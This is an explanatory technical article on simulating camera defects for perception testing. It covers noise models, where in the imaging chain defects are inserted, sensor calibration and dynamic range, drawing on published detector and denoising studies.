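# Simulating camera sensor and image-pipeline defects for perception testing

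## How a camera makes an image and where defects are simulated

Camera-defect simulation produces images with defects such as noise, blur, wrong exposure or a dirty lens, to test software that interprets images. The software is usually a perception system, a trained neural network that finds objects or labels every pixel for a car or a robot. Engineers simulate these defects because the real conditions are rare, sometimes dangerous, and hard to label. For *Rawgment*, Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) collected dark and shaken photographs at Sony to test a person detector. They had to reprocess each picture by hand, often several times, before they could see where the people were.

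A hazard analysis can supply the list of defects to simulate. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted a method from the chemical industry in which experts combine each parameter of a system with guide words such as "more", "less" or "no". They divided a vision system into seven parts, from light source to algorithm, with the camera split into optomechanics and electronics. Their 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, from which they produced 947 entries over a year of work. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects, and "less" applied to exposure gives an image too dark to hold detail.

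Existing test data cover few of these hazards. Zendel and colleagues judged 289 entries relevant to stereo vision (measuring depth with two cameras) and searched three popular datasets for them. KITTI, a set of road scenes, contained the most, with 76, and many sensor effects appeared in none of the three. Zendel and colleagues treat each missing hazard as an informal specification for a new test case. An entry such as "less exposure" names a deviation, but the tester still needs an amount, a way to make the image, and correct labels for the objects in it.

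### From light to detection

The lens focuses light from the scene into an image on the sensor. Every lens spreads each point of the scene into a small patch, the point spread function (PSF), and convolving a sharp image with the PSF reproduces the lens's blur. Defocus and aberrations enlarge the patch. Reflections between lens elements add flare and ghost images. The corners of the frame also receive less light than the centre, an effect called vignetting. Soiling, which is mud, dust, water or other matter on the lens or its cover, blocks or bends light before the lens focuses it.

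A mosaic of colour filters covers the sensor. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has one red, two green and one blue filter, so every pixel measures only one colour. Some automotive sensors instead use one red filter and three clear ones in each block. Detail finer than the pixel grid can resolve turns into false stripes, known as moiré.

Each pixel converts photons that pass through its filter into electrons and accumulates them during the exposure, so anything that moves in that time smears. A pixel can hold a limited amount of charge, called its full-well capacity, and highlights clip above that limit. Photons arrive at random, which causes shot noise, and the readout circuits add read noise. Many sensors read their rows one after another, which distorts the shape of moving objects (rolling shutter). An amplifier then applies gain, and a converter rounds each voltage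 to a whole number. The result is the raw image, which has one value per pixel, roughly proportional to light.

Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, a simulator for robot sensors, write most of this as one formula for the intensity *I* of a pixel:

*I* = Γ( min( ∫ φ d*t*, FWC ) + *N* )

Here φ is the light reaching the pixel, the integral runs over the exposure time, FWC is the full-well capacity and *N* is noise. Γ stands for what happens to the value afterwards, including quantisation and image processing. The nesting gives the order of events: motion blur forms inside the integral, clipping follows, and the processing acts on signal and noise together. (Strictly, shot noise belongs inside the clip, since it arises while the charge accumulates. The formula lumps it with read noise.)

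The image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into a finished one. It demosaics the image, estimating the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels. It also suppresses noise, scales the colour channels so that white surfaces look white, converts the sensor's colours to a standard colour space, and applies a tone curve that brightens the shadows and reduces the result to fewer bits, usually eight. Manufacturers differ in the steps they use and their order. A badly tuned ISP leaves colour casts, smeared texture or bright halos around edges. An encoder may then compress the finished image, and a faulty data link may lose parts of it.

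The detector comes last. Most detectors are trained on finished images, but *ILLRAW* (2026) belongs to a growing line of work on detectors that take raw images directly. Tone-curve faults don't affect these detectors, and sensor noise reaches them without any processing to reduce it.

### Why the insertion point matters

The insertion point is the stage of the imaging chain where a simulation adds a defect. Every later stage alters its input, so the same defect produces a different image depending on its insertion point.

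| Insertion point | Defects that arise there | What later stages do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Scene light | Darkness, fog, flicker, motion during the exposure | Fewer photons make noise larger relative to the signal |
| Optics | Defocus, aberrations, flare, vignetting, soiling | The sensor adds noise on top of the blurred light, and that noise stays sharp |
| Raw data | Noise, hot pixels, dead rows, clipping, coarse quantisation | Demosaicing spreads one bad pixel over its neighbours; the tone curve magnifies errors in shadows |
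| Finished image | Wrong white balance, smeared texture, halos | Compression removes some fine detail |
| Transmitted data | Compression blocks, lost or damaged packets | Nothing, unless the receiver conceals the damage |

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) expresses this idea as a causal model in which the environment, sensor, rendering step and final image form a chain of variables. A robustness test intervenes on one variable, which changes the variables after it but not those before it. In this model, a filter that adds "sensor noise" to a finished photograph intervenes on the wrong variable, because it changes the final image instead of the sensor.

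The usual noise filter adds an independent random number to every colour value of every pixel, but real sensor noise goes through the ISP first. In simple linear demosaicing, a pixel under a green filter takes its red value from the mean of two red neighbours. Its red noise therefore has about 0.71 times the original strength and is partly shared with both neighbours. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) states more generally that noise after demosaicing is correlated and no longer white. A denoiser then removes some of this noise and leaves blotches instead of grain.

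The tone curve scales any remaining noise unevenly. With the display curve *y* = *x*^(1/2.2), where *x* runs from 0 to 1, a small error in *x* is multiplied by the slope of the curve, which is about 5.6 at 1% of full scale and 0.66 at 50%. The same read noise is therefore about eight times stronger in deep shadow than in the mid-tones. According to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024), pixel values at the end of the pipeline are no longer directly related to the number of photons, so a filter applied there cannot determine how much noise each pixel should have.

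Blur filters, by contrast, remove noise that should stay. Yoshimura and colleagues point out that read noise enters after the exposure has ended, so camera shake can't smooth it. Yet a filter that averages nine pixels of a noisy photograph cuts the standard deviation of its read noise to a third. They correct this by adding the missing noise back. For blur weights *w*ₖ that sum to 1, the read-noise part of the correction has a variance of (1 − Σ*w*ₖ²) times the original read-noise variance, and a further term restores the photon noise.

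They also measured the effect on a person detector using average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false alarms. The team trained the detector on 18,880 images taken mostly in easy conditions, randomly altering colour and brightness during training. The 2,800 test images were taken in extreme darkness or very high contrast, about half of them with strong camera shake. With only a tone curve as the ISP, AP was 0.193 when the alterations were applied after the curve and 0.409 when they were applied before it. Matching the noise as well raised AP to 0.446.

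That doubling is real, but it applies narrowly. With an elaborate ISP that experts had tuned, alterations after the ISP already reached 0.452, and hardware limits kept the team from trying alterations before it. The team had also tuned the strength of the "after" alterations for the elaborate ISP, which probably made them less effective with the bare curve. The experiment also concerns training, whereas a tester needs images on which a detector fails as it would on real ones.

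### Filters on finished images

The easiest way to simulate a defect is to filter a labelled photograph. The tester needs only the dataset, the labels usually carry over unchanged, and the filtering takes almost no computation. Most detector benchmarks of this kind derive from ImageNet-C, a set of fifteen corruptions first made for image classifiers. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), which sorts corruptions by cause and effect, describes how later researchers extended the set to nineteen, adapted it to infrared images, and built a related set of twenty from the geometry of the scene.

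The method is still in regular use. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applies mixed corruptions to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and finds that four recent detectors (three YOLO models and RT-DETR) all lose accuracy steadily as severity rises. Such curves are good for comparing detectors under the same corruption. They are much less useful for predicting results with a particular camera, because a severity level, the benchmark's numbered setting for strength, doesn't correspond to any particular exposure time, gain or amount of light. The source photographs also already contain noise, blur and compression from the cameras that took them.

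### Changes to raw data

A tester can add a defect to a raw image and then run the ISP, so that the defect goes through demosaicing, denoising and the tone curve as it would in a camera. The tester needs raw files, a noise model calibrated to the sensor, and an ISP that runs offline. This method still takes little computation.

*RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, RAW-Bench, with 17 types of corruption. The benchmark simulates low light by multiplying the raw values by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.4, then adding shot and read noise to suit the new level. It simulates a damaged sensor by drawing black lines and white dots into the data. Simulating fog requires the distance to each point in the scene, which is estimated with a neural network. The benchmark leaves out ISP faults, such as wrong white balance, because they arise after the raw stage.

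The main difficulty is that raw images are scarce. PASCAL RAW, the raw dataset used in the detection tests, has 4,259 images, while ImageNet, a collection of ordinary images, has more than a million. Researchers therefore also reconstruct raw data from finished photographs. They undo the tone curve and colour corrections, apply the defect, and run the image through the pipeline again. To reverse the processing, some methods use information the camera saved with the picture, and others use a hand-built inverse or a neural network. None can recover what the ISP discarded, though a neural network can estimate it.

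Even a genuine raw image was captured at a fixed exposure, so highlights that clipped in the original stay clipped when the tester lowers the simulated exposure. A real camera at the lower exposure would have recorded the lost detail, such as clouds in a bright sky. Lens defects are also hard to simulate accurately on a raw image. RAW-Bench simulates vignetting by applying a mask to the raw values, which darkens signal and noise by the same factor. A real lens dims the light before it reaches the pixel, so shot noise falls only with the square root of the light and read noise does not fall at all. The simulated corners therefore have less noise than real ones.

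### Rendering through a modelled camera

The remaining approach starts with a three-dimensional scene instead of a photograph. The tester builds the scene, computes the light that leaves it, and passes that light through a model of the lens and sensor. In *Optimizing Image Acquisition Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Blasinski, Farrell and colleagues assembled such a chain from open-source packages. ISET3d manages the scene and runs PBRT, a ray tracer that computes how light of each wavelength passes through the surfaces of a lens and falls on the sensor. ISETCam converts that light into pixel voltages and digital values, given a pixel size, a filter pattern and noise levels, and applies a basic ISP. ISETAuto contains the scripts that train and test networks on the resulting driving scenes.

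The tester needs detailed data about both the scene and the lens. For *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2019) built a database of models of more than 200 buildings, 100 vehicles and 80 pedestrians, and used a traffic simulator to place the moving objects. The lens model needs a prescription that gives the shape and refractive index of every surface, which manufacturers seldom publish. The scene also needs full spectra, because ordinary red-green-blue renderings have already merged the wavelengths that a new colour filter would separate.

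A ray tracer labels every pixel with its object and distance, and lets the tester change one property of the camera while keeping the scene the same. Liu and colleagues compared two sensors that differed only in pixel size, 3 and 6 micrometres. The detector did equally well with both out to about 40 metres. Beyond that, the smaller pixels gave it roughly 5 metres more range at equal accuracy. These were daytime scenes, and the larger pixels might well do better in low light.

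The other drawback was computing time. In 2018, Blasinski and colleagues needed about ten minutes to produce a single image of 640 × 480 pixels on a machine with two eight-core processors. At that rate, one machine would have taken about fifteen days to produce their 2,200 training images, so they rented many machines in the cloud.

VisionSIM instead renders a sharp, noise-free sequence once, in the graphics program Blender, and applies the sensor models afterwards. A tester can then simulate many exposure times or gains from one sequence without rendering again. To create motion blur, the simulator adds up many closely spaced frames, as in the integral above. Rendering all those frames would be slow, so it renders only as many as the motion requires and interpolates the rest with a neural network. For one test scene at 6,400 frames per second, this cut the total time from just over four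 hours to just under four minutes.

Jungerman and colleagues report that common interpolation networks are unreliable on high-dynamic-range frames without tone mapping, which are the frames needed to model clipping. VisionSIM's ordinary-camera model covers exposure, clipping, noise, gain and quantisation, with baseline versions of the ISP steps. Lens aberrations and fixed-pattern noise (a constant offset from pixel to pixel) could be added. The ISET tools are therefore a more complete starting point for simulating a blurred or dirty lens, while VisionSIM is better suited to sweeping sensor settings over long sequences.

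### Fidelity and detector scores

Physical fidelity is how closely simulated images match the real camera's images in measurable properties such as noise, sharpness and colour. Functional fidelity is how closely a perception system's successes and failures on simulated images match those on real ones. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the system's behaviour on simulated and real images. Neither kind of fidelity guarantees the other. For example, a simulator may reproduce a sensor's noise to within a few per cent and still have low functional fidelity if the detector fails on a texture that the renderer got wrong.

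The checks published with VisionSIM test physical fidelity but not functional fidelity. For an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of full frames, simulated counts differed from a real recording by 1.5% for brightening and 5.8% for darkening. Other comparisons cover laser, thermal and single-photon sensors, but none covers the ordinary colour camera. The ISET study of pixel size leaves functional fidelity open for a different reason. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on 8,000 real driving images and tested it on 1,500 synthetic ones, so the scores combine the effect of the camera with an unmeasured sim-to-real gap. That gap is presumably similar for both sensors, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone.

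Those scores depend on intersection over union (IoU). A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. For a predicted box and a true one, IoU is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A prediction counts as a hit if its IoU passes a set threshold and its class is right.

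To compute AP, the evaluator ranks all predictions by confidence and moves down the list. At each step, precision is the share of predictions so far that are hits, and recall is the share of true objects found. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over object classes. For segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the usual score is mean IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of each class, averaged over the classes.

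The measured effect of a defect depends on the IoU threshold. Blasinski and colleagues count a hit at an IoU of 0.5, while Yoshimura and colleagues average AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box above is a hit at 0.5 and a miss at every threshold from 0.7 upwards, so a blur that only makes outlines vague can leave the first score almost unchanged and lower the second. AP also sums over all confidence levels, whereas a car on the road runs its detector at one fixed confidence threshold. A defect that lowers every confidence value equally would leave AP unchanged but could still make the car miss pedestrians.

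## Sensor noise and defective pixels

Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect sensor would record noise, called photon shot noise. The number of electrons a pixel collects follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If a pixel collects 100 electrons on average from a steadily lit surface, its count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of 10. Shot noise grows with the square root of the light, so a brighter pixel has more noise in absolute terms but less relative to its signal.

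The sensor adds noise of its own. Heat frees electrons in the silicon even in darkness, and this dark current accumulates throughout the exposure. The number of dark electrons also follows a Poisson distribution. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, a study of low-light enhancement, gives their rate as

*S* = *Q* *C* *T*^(3/2) exp(−*E* / 2*kT*)

where *Q* is the area of the pixel, *C* a constant for the sensor, *T* the absolute temperature, *E* the band gap of the semiconductor and *k* Boltzmann's constant. With silicon's band gap of 1.12 electronvolts, the rate doubles about every nine degrees near room temperature. A sensor that warms from 20 to 65 °C collects roughly 24 times as many dark electrons, so a noise test for a car camera should specify a temperature as well as a light level.

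Read noise is the random error that the amplifier and other circuits add as they turn charge into a voltage. Some authors, including Zeng, count dark current as part of it. Quantisation noise comes from rounding that voltage to a whole number. The rounding error is spread evenly between minus and plus half a step, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.29 steps.

Two further kinds of noise have a visible structure. Row noise appears as faint horizontal stripes because small voltage fluctuations during readout shift all the pixels in a row together. Fixed-pattern noise comes from manufacturing differences that give each pixel a slightly different offset. Row noise changes with every frame but the fixed pattern does not, so averaging many frames removes only the row noise. A simulated video should therefore use the same fixed pattern in every frame and generate all other noise anew each time.

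### Signal-to-noise ratio

Independent variances add, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a pixel:

SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *D* + *R*²)

Here *N* is the number of electrons from light, *D* the number of dark electrons and *R* the read noise in electrons. In a sensor with 3 electrons of read noise and negligible dark current, a pixel holding 10,000 electrons has an SNR of 10,000/√10,009, or about 100. A pixel holding 25 has an SNR of 25/√34, or about 4.3. If the sensor is hot enough to add 50 dark electrons to each pixel, the brighter pixel's SNR hardly changes, but the dimmer pixel's falls to about 2.7. The camera can subtract the average dark signal, but the random variation around it remains.

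Suppose the camera maps 10,000 electrons to 1.0 and then applies the display curve *y* = *x*^(1/2.2). Before the curve, the noise is 0.0100 in the bright pixel and 0.00058 in the dark one. The curve's slope is 0.45 at the bright pixel and 11.9 at the dark one, so the noise in the finished image is about 0.0045 in the bright pixel and 0.0070 in the dark one, whose value there is only 0.066.

A filter that adds Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere, say 0.0058, would be about a quarter too strong in the bright pixel and a sixth too weak in the dark one. The error would be larger in the raw values, where the bright pixel has 17 times the noise of the dark one. The curve reduces this difference because it is close to a square root, which evens out shot noise. Many real cameras brighten shadows more than this simple curve does, and white balance usually amplifies red and blue, along with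 their noise, more than green.

The standard model for raw images combines both kinds of noise in two numbers. In this Poisson-Gaussian model, a pixel with mean value μ has the variance

σ² = *a*μ + *b*

where *a* is the pixel value that one electron produces and *b* is the variance of the read noise. In the example, *a* is 0.0001 and *b* is 0.00000009. To synthesise noise, a program divides the clean value by *a* to get the expected number of electrons, draws a Poisson count with that mean, multiplies it by *a*, and adds a Gaussian number with variance *b*.

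### Calibrating the model

Both *a* and *b* depend on the camera and its gain, which photographers set as ISO. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, measured them for two Sony cameras and the two main lenses of an iPhone 11 Pro. They took pairs of photos of an evenly lit poster board at many exposure times. Subtracting one photo in a pair from the other cancels uneven lighting and fixed patterns, and half the variance of the difference is the variance of the random noise. They discarded images close to black or white, where clipping would distort the result, and fitted a line to the noise variance against the mean pixel value. The line's slope is *a* and its intercept is *b*.

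Dark frames, taken with no light reaching the sensor, record the noise that does not depend on light. Bhatt and Kaiser took ten at each ISO setting and added a randomly chosen one to the synthetic shot noise in place of the Gaussian term. This made the iPhone noise more realistic but did not measurably improve the Sony noise. Their dark frames had a one-second exposure. Car cameras use much shorter exposures, so dark frames for them should match the exposure time and temperature of the images being simulated. Zeng also takes bias frames, which are dark frames at the shortest possible exposure, to separate the two kinds of light-independent noise. Bias frames contain circuit noise and almost no dark current.

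Calibration data can look good and still be wrong. At ISO 3200, the points for the iPhone's main camera lay almost perfectly on a line (*R*² = 0.9995), yet the fitted noise levelled off as ISO rose, which is physically impossible. Bhatt and Kaiser then photographed textured scenes at the same settings and found much more noise. The phone smooths uniform areas, such as the blank poster board used for calibration, even in files labelled as raw. They corrected the model with a power law, *a* = *k* · ISO^*m*, fitted to textured images at two middle ISO settings. The same error could occur with any camera whose firmware filters its raw data.

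To check the result, they ran a denoising network that had not been trained on these cameras on both real and synthetic noise. They measured its output by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a 3 dB increase means half the mean squared error. For the iPhone's main camera, the network reached 25.9 dB on real noise. It scored 5.3 dB higher on noise from the manufacturer's profile and 1.9 dB higher on the calibrated noise. For the Sony cameras, calibration improved little on profiles measured by the software company Adobe. These tests reused the tuning images, which may make the calibrated model look slightly better than it is. Even so, synthetic noise was easier to remove than real noise for all four cameras, so a detector test that uses it may be somewhat too easy.

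### Noise in very low light

The two-number model works well in daylight and moderate darkness. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2020) extends it to scenes so dark that the image needs amplifying 100 to 300 times. It adds row noise and quantisation, and replaces Gaussian read noise with the Tukey lambda, a long-tailed distribution that produces more extreme values. In one comparison with dark frames, the Tukey lambda fitted with an *R*² of 0.972, against 0.886 for the Gaussian. The tails come partly from flaws in the silicon that capture and release electrons at random, making a pixel jump between levels.

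*Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) adds a colour bias to the noise model. A camera file records a black level, the value that stands for no light, but the true value differs slightly from it and varies between colour channels. After 100-fold amplification, an error of one step becomes 100 steps, and dark areas turn purple or green. To see how much each noise component matters, the team trained the same denoising network on increasingly complete synthetic noise and tested it on real Sony photographs. The scores are for images that needed 250-fold amplification.

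| Noise in the training images | PSNR on real images (dB) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise, Gaussian approximation of shot noise | 35.67 |
| With true Poisson shot noise | 37.27 |
| With long-tailed read noise as well | 38.20 |
| With colour bias as well | 40.44 |
| With row noise as well | 40.55 |
| With quantisation as well | 40.60 |
| Real pairs of noisy and clean images | 40.59 |

Training with the full model worked as well as training on real data, and modelling colour bias brought the largest single gain. Modelling row noise improved PSNR by only 0.11 dB, although its stripes are easy to see. PSNR averages errors over all pixels and depends little on their pattern, so a detector may well be more sensitive to stripes than PSNR is.

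In *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) still saw colour casts both after training with black-level errors and with Wei and colleagues' calibrated model, so they added a separate network that estimates the error and corrects it before denoising. The black level depends mainly on ISO, but it also drifts with exposure time and temperature. A simulator of night images should therefore draw a new offset for each image rather than use the black level recorded in the file.

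Bhatt and Kaiser found fixed-pattern noise irrelevant in modern sensors, while Mohammadi and colleagues and Zeng consider it serious in low light. The amount of amplification probably explains the difference, since a pattern too faint to matter in an ordinary photograph becomes visible at a gain of 100 or 200. A tester can measure the pattern by averaging many dark frames, which cancels the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern plus the black-level error. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) describes earlier work that averaged hundreds of frames at each ISO setting.

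Some researchers have replaced the formulas with neural networks. *Dark Noise Diffusion* argues that physical models still differ from real noise, and uses a diffusion model to generate low-light noise. Such networks often learn from pairs of noisy and clean photographs. *Learning Physics-Informed Noise Models from Dark Frames for Low-Light Raw Image Denoising* (2023) warns that they can learn flaws in the pairs as if they were noise, and trains its model on dark frames instead.

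How exact the calibration must be depends on its purpose. Wei and colleagues used noise settings from three other cameras to train denoisers for a camera and lost little quality. A network trained on a wide range of noise can work on a camera nobody measured. But a tester who wants to know when a particular camera will fail needs an accurate calibration of that camera, because the answer depends on how strong its noise is.

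### Adding noise to a finished image

A tester who has only finished photographs can still add the noise at the correct insertion point, in these steps:

1. Invert the tone curve, so that values are again proportional to light.
2. Invert the colour matrix and divide out the white-balance gains, to return to the sensor's own colours.
3. At each pixel, keep only the colour that its filter would have passed.
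4. Convert the values to electrons, and reduce them if the test calls for less light.
5. Draw a Poisson count for each pixel, add the sensor's other noise, apply the gain, then clip and round.
6. Run the result through the whole ISP, including demosaicing, denoising, the tone curve and compression.

Clipping, denoising and compression have no inverse. Local tone mapping, which brightens each area according to its surroundings, is hard to undo because no single curve describes it. Rounding to eight bits does relatively little harm. With the display curve and 10,000 electrons at full scale, one step near white corresponds to 86 electrons. The rounding error is then about 25 electrons, compared with 100 electrons of shot noise.

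The simulation must also account for noise already in the photograph. If a tester darkens a raw image by multiplying it by *c* and keeps the same gain, the old noise shrinks by the same factor, and the variance still to add is *c*(1 − *c*)*N* + (1 − *c*²)*R*². For a pixel of 10,000 electrons at half brightness, a program that treats the source as clean makes the noise 22% too strong. At a hundredth of the brightness, the error is only 0.5%. Yoshimura and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated photographs of a colour chart, where the existing noise hardly mattered after strong darkening but caused a clear mismatch after mild darkening. In a finished photograph, the ISP has altered the old noise by an unknown amount, so the safest approach is to start with clean daylight images and darken them heavily.

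Wei and colleagues passed their synthetic raw noise through a simple ISP and trained a denoiser on the finished images. On real images with 250-fold amplification, the denoiser reached 22.95 dB, close to the 23.15 dB of a network trained on real pairs. A denoiser trained with the simpler Gaussian noise model reached 16.64 dB. Their ISP applied white balance, colour correction and a measured tone curve, but it merged each block of four pixels instead of demosaicing them. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main ways processing changes noise.

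### Correlated noise

Linear demosaicing spreads the noise in each red measurement across nine red values, because the measurement has a weight of 1 at its own pixel, 1/2 at the four pixels beside it and 1/4 at the four diagonal ones. The noise in a measured red pixel has a correlation of 0.71 with the noise in the interpolated pixel next to it. The colour matrix then mixes the three channels, so noise in red also appears in green and blue.

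A denoiser extends the noise correlation further because it replaces each pixel with an average of similar pixels nearby. It can average many pixels on a smooth road surface but only a few near an edge, so the remaining noise is coarser in smooth areas than along edges.

Demosaicing correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, which affects a detector because its first layers combine those pixels. If the noise in 16 pixels is independent, averaging them reduces its standard deviation to a quarter. If the 16 red values of a 4 × 4 block come from linear demosaicing, averaging them leaves about 0.41 of the original red noise, 1.6 times as much as in the independent case. Independent noise added to a finished image can therefore match the real noise level at each pixel and still be too easy for a network to average away.

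### Dead and hot pixels

A dead pixel does not respond to light and usually stays black, while a stuck pixel keeps another constant value, often white. A hot pixel responds to light but has an unusually large dark current, so its brightness depends on exposure time and temperature. For example, a hot pixel that collects 3,000 dark electrons per second gains 3 electrons in an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, which nobody would notice in daylight. In 1/30 of a second it gains 100, and if it would otherwise hold 25 electrons like its neighbours, it appears five times as bright as they do. A fault in the readout circuits can also disable a whole row or column.

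The white dots that Cui and colleagues draw into raw data for RAW-Bench imitate stuck pixels fairly well. To simulate hot pixels, a tester needs a fixed map of their positions and a dark current for each one, so that the program can compute the extra electrons at every exposure. The same map should apply to every frame of a video.

A simulation should add defective pixels before demosaicing, which turns a single bad red value into a coloured spot three pixels wide. Most ISPs try to repair defects before demosaicing by replacing pixels listed as defective at the factory, and many also replace any pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours of the same colour. A simulation without this repair step exaggerates the effect of defects. The repair can also cause errors, since a distant tail light may cover only a pixel or two and look like a defect.

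### Detection tests on raw and low-light images

Three recent studies trained detectors on LOD, a set of 2,230 real low-light raw images from a Canon camera. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) and *ILLRAW* each propose an adapter, a small trainable module that prepares raw data for a standard detector. All three report mAP for the detector RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

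| Input or adapter | Guo and colleagues | *RAWild*, Liu and colleagues | *ILLRAW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ISP | 0.591 with 8-bit data, 0.673 with full raw data | 0.588 | 0.594 |
| Raw data with little or no processing | 0.651 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Dark-ISP adapter | 0.704 | 0.556 | not tested |
| RAWild adapter | not tested | 0.691 | not tested |
| ILLRAW adapter | not tested | not tested | 0.623 |

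Each adapter scored highest in its own study, but the reasons are less clear. In Guo and colleagues' tests, switching from 8-bit to full raw data raised the standard ISP's score by 0.082, and the new adapter added only another 0.031. The same adapter scored below the standard ISP when Liu and colleagues trained it. Their own adapter beat the standard ISP by 0.103 with a ResNet-50 backbone, but by only 0.001 with a Swin Transformer backbone.

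The benefit of raw input also varies with the detector. *ILLRAW* tests detectors on AODRaw, a set of 7,785 real raw images covering daylight, darkness, rain and fog. With Cascade R-CNN, raw and finished images gave almost the same mAP, 0.181 and 0.184. With Deformable DETR, raw images scored clearly higher, at 0.205 against 0.166. The ILLRAW adapter raised the raw scores to 0.233 with Cascade R-CNN and 0.223 with Deformable DETR.

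None of these comparisons changes the noise alone. More bits preserve finer differences in brightness, and an adapter changes how the values are spread. In the Cascade R-CNN tests, for example, the raw version with a gamma curve scored 0.181, and a separately trained version without the curve scored 0.168. A gamma curve doesn't remove noise, so this small gap comes from the spread of the values, unless differences in training explain it.

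Guo and colleagues' tests with a denoiser come closer to measuring the effect of noise. When they cleaned the raw images with a pretrained denoising network before training the detector, mAP on LOD fell from 0.673 with the standard ISP to 0.647. On NOD, a second low-light dataset, it fell from 0.283 to 0.274 for a Sony camera and from 0.274 to 0.222 for a Nikon. In contrast, Wei and colleagues found in 2021 that denoising raised the average number of objects detected by off-the-shelf recognition software from 1.55 to 3.43 per image. The software detected an average of 4.23 in long-exposure photographs of the same scenes.

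Training probably explains much of the contrast. Guo and colleagues trained their detectors on dark, noisy images, from which the networks could learn to tolerate noise, while the off-the-shelf software had no special training for such images. The pretrained denoiser may also have been a poor match for the Canon and Nikon cameras. Either way, the loss from noise measured on one detector isn't a reliable estimate for a detector trained differently.

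Synthetic images can understate the benefit of raw input. Guo and colleagues also made dark raw images from COCO by reversing the ISP and adding noise from Wei and colleagues' model. With the standard ISP, using full raw data instead of 8-bit data raised mAP by only 0.001 on these images (from 0.214 to 0.215), compared with 0.082 on the real images of LOD. The two datasets use different versions of mAP, but the gain is probably smaller on the synthetic images because COCO photographs have only eight bits to begin with, and reversing the ISP can't restore the lost brightness steps.

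*RAWild* uses a simulator that varies exposure, light colour, colour filters, black level and bit depth, but adds no shot or read noise. The simulator can darken an image by three stops, a factor of eight. With 3 electrons of read noise, a real pixel's SNR falls from 13.8 to 4.3 when its signal drops from 200 electrons to 25. In the simulated image, signal and noise shrink together, so the SNR stays near 13.8, apart from rounding. Liu and colleagues show that detectors trained on linear raw data lose accuracy sharply when exposure, light colour or bit depth changes, but that result concerns brightness and colour rather than noise. The dark version of PASCAL RAW, which both *RAWild* and *ILLRAW* use, is also synthetic. Cui and colleagues describe it as identical to the original except for brightness, so scores on it are weak evidence about real night-time noise.

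Yoshimura and colleagues' 2022 noise-matching test is still the comparison that best isolates noise, as it changed only the noise of the training images. A tester can apply the same principle to a finished detector by simulating one clean raw image with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 electrons at full scale, then amplifying all three versions to the same brightness. The scene and labels stay the same, but with 3 electrons of read noise, the SNR of a mid-grey surface at 18% of full scale is about 42, 13 and 3.5, respectively.

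## Exposure, dynamic range and bit depth

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the sensor while it captures one image. It depends on the scene, the lens aperture and the exposure time. Gain brightens the image afterwards but adds no light. A pixel saturates at its full-well capacity, so a white van and the sky behind it can merge into one white patch. At the dark end, the read noise sets a lower limit, called the noise floor, below which signals are lost in the noise.

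Dynamic range is the ratio between the two limits, usually in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 log₁₀(full-well capacity / read noise)

A pixel with a full-well capacity of 10,000 electrons and 3 electrons of read noise has a dynamic range of about 3,300 to 1, or 70 dB. Doubling the ratio adds 6 dB. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) gives 60 to 70 dB for a conventional sensor and about 120 dB for a typical outdoor scene. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the range of a scene at a tunnel mouth can reach 180 dB. *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) lists the fisheye cameras used for its driving dataset at 120 dB, or a million to 1, which is 300 times the ratio of the example pixel.

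Low bit depth can narrow the dynamic range further. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 levels, so with 10,000 electrons at full scale, each step is 2.4 electrons. The rounding error of 0.7 electrons raises the noise floor only from 3 electrons to 3.1. With 8 bits, each step is 39 electrons, the rounding error is 11, and the range falls to 59 dB. Recording 120 dB in equal steps takes about 20 bits. The published WoodScape images have 24 bits per pixel, presumably eight for each colour, so a tone curve has already compressed the sensor's range into far fewer levels. A tester who starts from these files doesn't have the full 120 dB that the sensor measured.

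The lens also limits dynamic range. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2025), a simulation study of sensors for tunnels and night driving, estimates that light reflected between two lens surfaces typically reaches the sensor with less than a ten-thousandth of its source's intensity. At one ten-thousandth, a headlight 100,000 times brighter than the dark roadside would still cast a ghost image ten times brighter than the roadside. A simulation that combines a 120 dB sensor with a perfect lens therefore overstates the dynamic range the camera can capture.

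### Combining several exposures

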